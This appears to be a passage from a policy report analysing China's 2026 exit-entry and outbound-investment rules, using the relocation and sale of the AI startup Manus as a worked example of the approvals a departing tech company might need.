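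China has long controlled the travel of officials, nuclear scientists and executives at state companies, but extending these controls to private businesses was unusual. Officials reportedly chose people for their individual importance to the country rather than their seniority or employer. Some engineers previously had to report their trips but did not necessarily need permission.

Bloomberg's sources said the plan "isn't necessarily linked to the Manus saga". Officials also seem to have been concerned about travel before the sale, since the Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that they had told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. The Manus case may have made them stricter, but the only evidence of a connection is that the two events came close together.

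No agency published the restrictions, so founders could not check beforehand whether the restrictions covered them. It is unclear how many people need approval, who decides, and on what grounds officials refuse. Neither the companies nor the industry ministry answered Bloomberg's requests for comment.

These approvals could stop a departure that the investment rules wouldn't cover. If a researcher quit DeepSeek and flew to Singapore with no code and no company, there might be no investment to review and no export to license, but the researcher might still need permission to travel. Bloomberg warns that such controls could lead ambitious engineers to leave earlier in their careers, before officials consider them important enough to restrict.

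### The new exit and entry rules

The State Council also revised the general rules on leaving and entering China in the 19-article Regulation on Exit and Entry Administration (Order No. 841). Mok's *State Council, Regulations for the Control of Entry and Exit* (2026) dates the regulation to 22 July. The government published it on 31 July, and it took effect on 15 September.

Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026) presents the regulation mainly as a way to protect travellers, with official warnings about dangerous destinations, and only briefly mentions that it "refines restrictive measures". By contrast, Asia Times (2026) describes an effort to stop experienced engineers from leaking know-how in industries under export control.

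Both descriptions have support in the text. Article 2 covers travel warnings, while Article 4 of the State Council's Order No. 841 (2026) gives officials three grounds for stopping Chinese citizens from leaving:

| Ground | Who can decide | Length of the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Detention for obtaining travel documents by fraud or crossing the border illegally | Immigration authorities | Six months to three years after the penalty ends |
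| Illegal acts abroad that endanger national security and interests | State Council departments or a provincial government | Six months to three years after returning |
| Breaking export-control, technology-export or similar rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security | Commerce and other State Council departments | No length stated |

The last ground matters most to technology founders. It connects the export rules to personal travel, and it sets no maximum period. Under this ground and Article 13 of the investment regulations, a founder who sends engineers to Singapore with restricted technology and no licence could lose the right to leave China.

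Song and Guan (2026), who are also lawyers at Han Kun, emphasise that officials need both a violation and a possible danger to security. An AI researcher's job or employer is not enough by itself. The regulation therefore does not provide a clear basis for the travel approvals that Bloomberg reported, because those depended on a person's importance. Song and Guan still advise companies to check for export problems when a core team relocates, an engineer joins a foreign competitor, or a sale moves technology abroad.

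The Japanese export-control organisation CISTEC (2026) connects Article 4 to the reported ban on Manus's chief executive. It thinks the article gives officials a clear legal basis for stopping people on national security grounds, even if they have not broken export rules. This overstates the technology clause, which requires a breach of some rule. Officials already had a broader power, which Song and Guan trace to Article 12 of the 2013 exit and entry law, so they did not need a new regulation to impose the March restrictions on Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao.

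Order No. 841 could give some founders more information than Xiao and Ji reportedly received. Article 6 requires officials to tell a person in writing the facts and legal basis for a ban and how to challenge it. Officials may withhold this notice if giving it could affect national security or a criminal investigation. They treated Manus as a security case, so founders in a similar dispute could easily fall under the exception.

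Quillette's opinion essay *Reasons to Leave China* makes the rules sound simpler and harsher than they are. It says officials can stop people from leaving if their departure would endanger "development interests", but the regulation lists those interests among its general aims, not as a ground for a ban under Article 4. It also says citizens who endanger security while abroad face a three-year ban, but three years is the maximum for illegal acts abroad. The essay reports that Manus's founders were preparing to return to Singapore, but it cites nobody who could confirm that they were free to travel.

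### Manus's steps under the rules now in force

The NDRC's detailed measures for outbound investment took effect on 1 December 2026. If a company took the same steps as Manus after that date, no single office could approve the whole plan, and the founders would need to examine each step separately.

| Step | Approval or filing | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Moving 40 engineers to Singapore | No general approval for relocation; export licence if they take restricted technology; travel approval for some leading AI staff, according to Bloomberg | What knowledge in an engineer's head counts as controlled; who needs travel approval |
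| Moving code | Licence for restricted technology; contract registration for unlisted technology; no export of banned technology | Whether an AI agent's planning software is on the export list; whether remote access counts as a transfer |
| Moving user data | Security assessment, standard contract or certification, depending on the data | How officials would treat records held abroad but accessible from China |
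| Putting the business under a new foreign parent | Filing or approval with the NDRC and MOFCOM if investors in China contribute assets; possible outbound security review | Who the investor is if only the founders benefit; how to value the code |
| Selling the company to an American buyer | Possible outbound security review of the disposal; possible foreign investment review if the buyer acquires a Chinese business | Whether sellers must apply first; how long a review takes; how officials would enforce it against the buyer |
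| Leaving before building anything | Possibly none; a filing if the founder still counts as a resident investor | When a Chinese citizen living abroad stops being a resident investor |

If the export catalogue does not list the technology, the company would mainly have to register its export contract, so moving the engineers and the code would cause little delay. If the code needed a licence, the move would take much longer. But the company might not know which category applied, because no entry in the catalogue clearly fits an AI agent.

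The change of parent raises a different problem, because the office that handles the filing depends partly on the amount invested. According to Global Times' *China's revised administrative measures for outbound investment take effect* (2026), companies need the NDRC's approval for projects in sensitive places or industries, but only have to make a filing for other direct investments. The NDRC handles filings by local companies for projects of $300 million or more, and provincial authorities handle smaller ones.

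Global Times gives weapons and cross-border water resources as examples of sensitive industries and does not mention AI. If AI agents are not sensitive, a company like Manus would only have to file. Investors valued Manus at $500 million in April 2025, so a filing based on the whole business would go to the NDRC. If the Beijing company contributed only code that it valued at $20 million, the filing could go to the provincial level. The company would avoid attention at first by declaring a low value, but this could look like concealment if Meta paid $2 billion for the business a few months later.

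MOFCOM might treat the same project differently. Under its 2014 measures, an investment that involves exporting restricted technology needs its approval, even if the destination is an ordinary one such as Singapore. Yu, Xie and Huang (2026) of Han Kun noted in July that Order No. 837 had not replaced those measures.

The final sale would be the hardest step to plan. A cautious buyer would now ask for the history of the code and might refuse to close until the sellers had spoken to the NDRC. But without a published procedure, the sellers could not tell the buyer how long the consultation would take or whether an informal answer would protect them later.

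A founder who leaves before building anything would avoid most of these questions, because she would have no code to export from China. Article 13 would affect her only if she brought controlled technology from an earlier job or later used engineers in China.

Her status as an investor is less certain. The regulations apply to individual residents "within China", which seems to exclude someone who has settled abroad. But in *当对外投资监管延伸至个人* (when outbound investment rules reach individuals), Yu, Xie and Huang warn that the rules may cover companies and assets in Singapore owned by long-term residents who still hold Chinese passports. Many of these residents have work permits or permanent residence in Singapore and keep property or other ties in China.

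The wording of the regulations favours a founder who has settled abroad. Their effect on a founder who moved last month and funded the new company with savings held in Beijing is less clear. If she left before building anything, she avoids the problem of exporting technology, but she may still have to file the investment.

### Implementation since July

The NDRC published a draft of its detailed measures for comment on 21 August and the final version, which has 76 articles, on 22 October. It released 23 sets of accompanying forms on 26 November. The measures took effect on 1 December, replacing the NDRC's 2017 measures. Xinhua's *China issues revised administrative measures for outbound investment* (2026) confirms that the final measures cover individual residents.

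The August draft gave individuals a procedure for applying for approval or filing an investment, according to the Chinese newspaper Futures Daily (2026). Lawyers told the newspaper that investors would not have to complete missing approvals or filings for existing holdings, because the draft had no retroactive clause. In July, EY gave more cautious advice, recommending that investors check existing projects against the current requirements, fix any procedural defects and report them to the authorities. The lawyers' reading is safest for individuals, whom the 2017 measures did not cover. A company that skipped a filing required by those measures has more reason to follow EY's advice.

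The measures also require more reporting after an investment. In an official question-and-answer (2026), an NDRC representative said some foreign governments had required Chinese parties to hand over technology or data, or dispose of shares. Investors must now report such demands, file annual reports, and give more information about money they reinvest abroad.

This reporting could cause a start-up trouble with Washington. If American officials ordered it to remove a Chinese shareholder, the shareholder might have to tell Beijing. It is less clear whether anyone would have to report a private buyer's request, such as Meta's condition that Manus have no remaining Chinese owners. Either way, founders would find it harder to present a gradual separation from China to American investors without Chinese officials learning about it.

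The NDRC's explanation covers filings, reports and services for investors, but not the outbound security review. The NDRC has promised new forms, answers to common questions and a better online system as next steps. Companies therefore have detailed instructions for ordinary filings but still no timetable for the review that matters most to a sale like Manus's.

Neither the October explanation nor Global Times' December article mentions a penalty or a reversed deal under Order No. 837. Both describe the new procedures, so the omission is weak evidence about enforcement. Officials contacted MiroMind privately in March, and if another company dropped a plan after similar contact, there would be no public penalty to report.

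National investment figures are little help in measuring the effect on start-ups. China Daily puts outbound direct investment at $63.5 billion for January to April, and Xinhua puts it at $128.62 billion for January to September. If the totals are comparable, the monthly average fell from about $15.9 billion in the first four months to $13 billion in the next five. But those five months began two months before the regulations took effect, and both totals cover every industry, so a start-up that moved 40 engineers and some code would barely affect either figure.

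Manus, independent again since September, is the clearest example of a company that stayed abroad after July. But it moved a year before the regulations took effect, and its new owners bought it back to satisfy Beijing, so its case does not show that a company could leave the same way today.

The buyback may have fallen under the new rules. Tencent and the other buyers reportedly bought their shares in July or August, and if they paid from inside China, they were making an outbound investment. No public record shows whether they made a filing for it. A restructuring for a Hong Kong listing could also fall under the rules, because moving shares or assets from the Singapore group to a Chinese parent could count as a disposal of assets abroad under Article 15.
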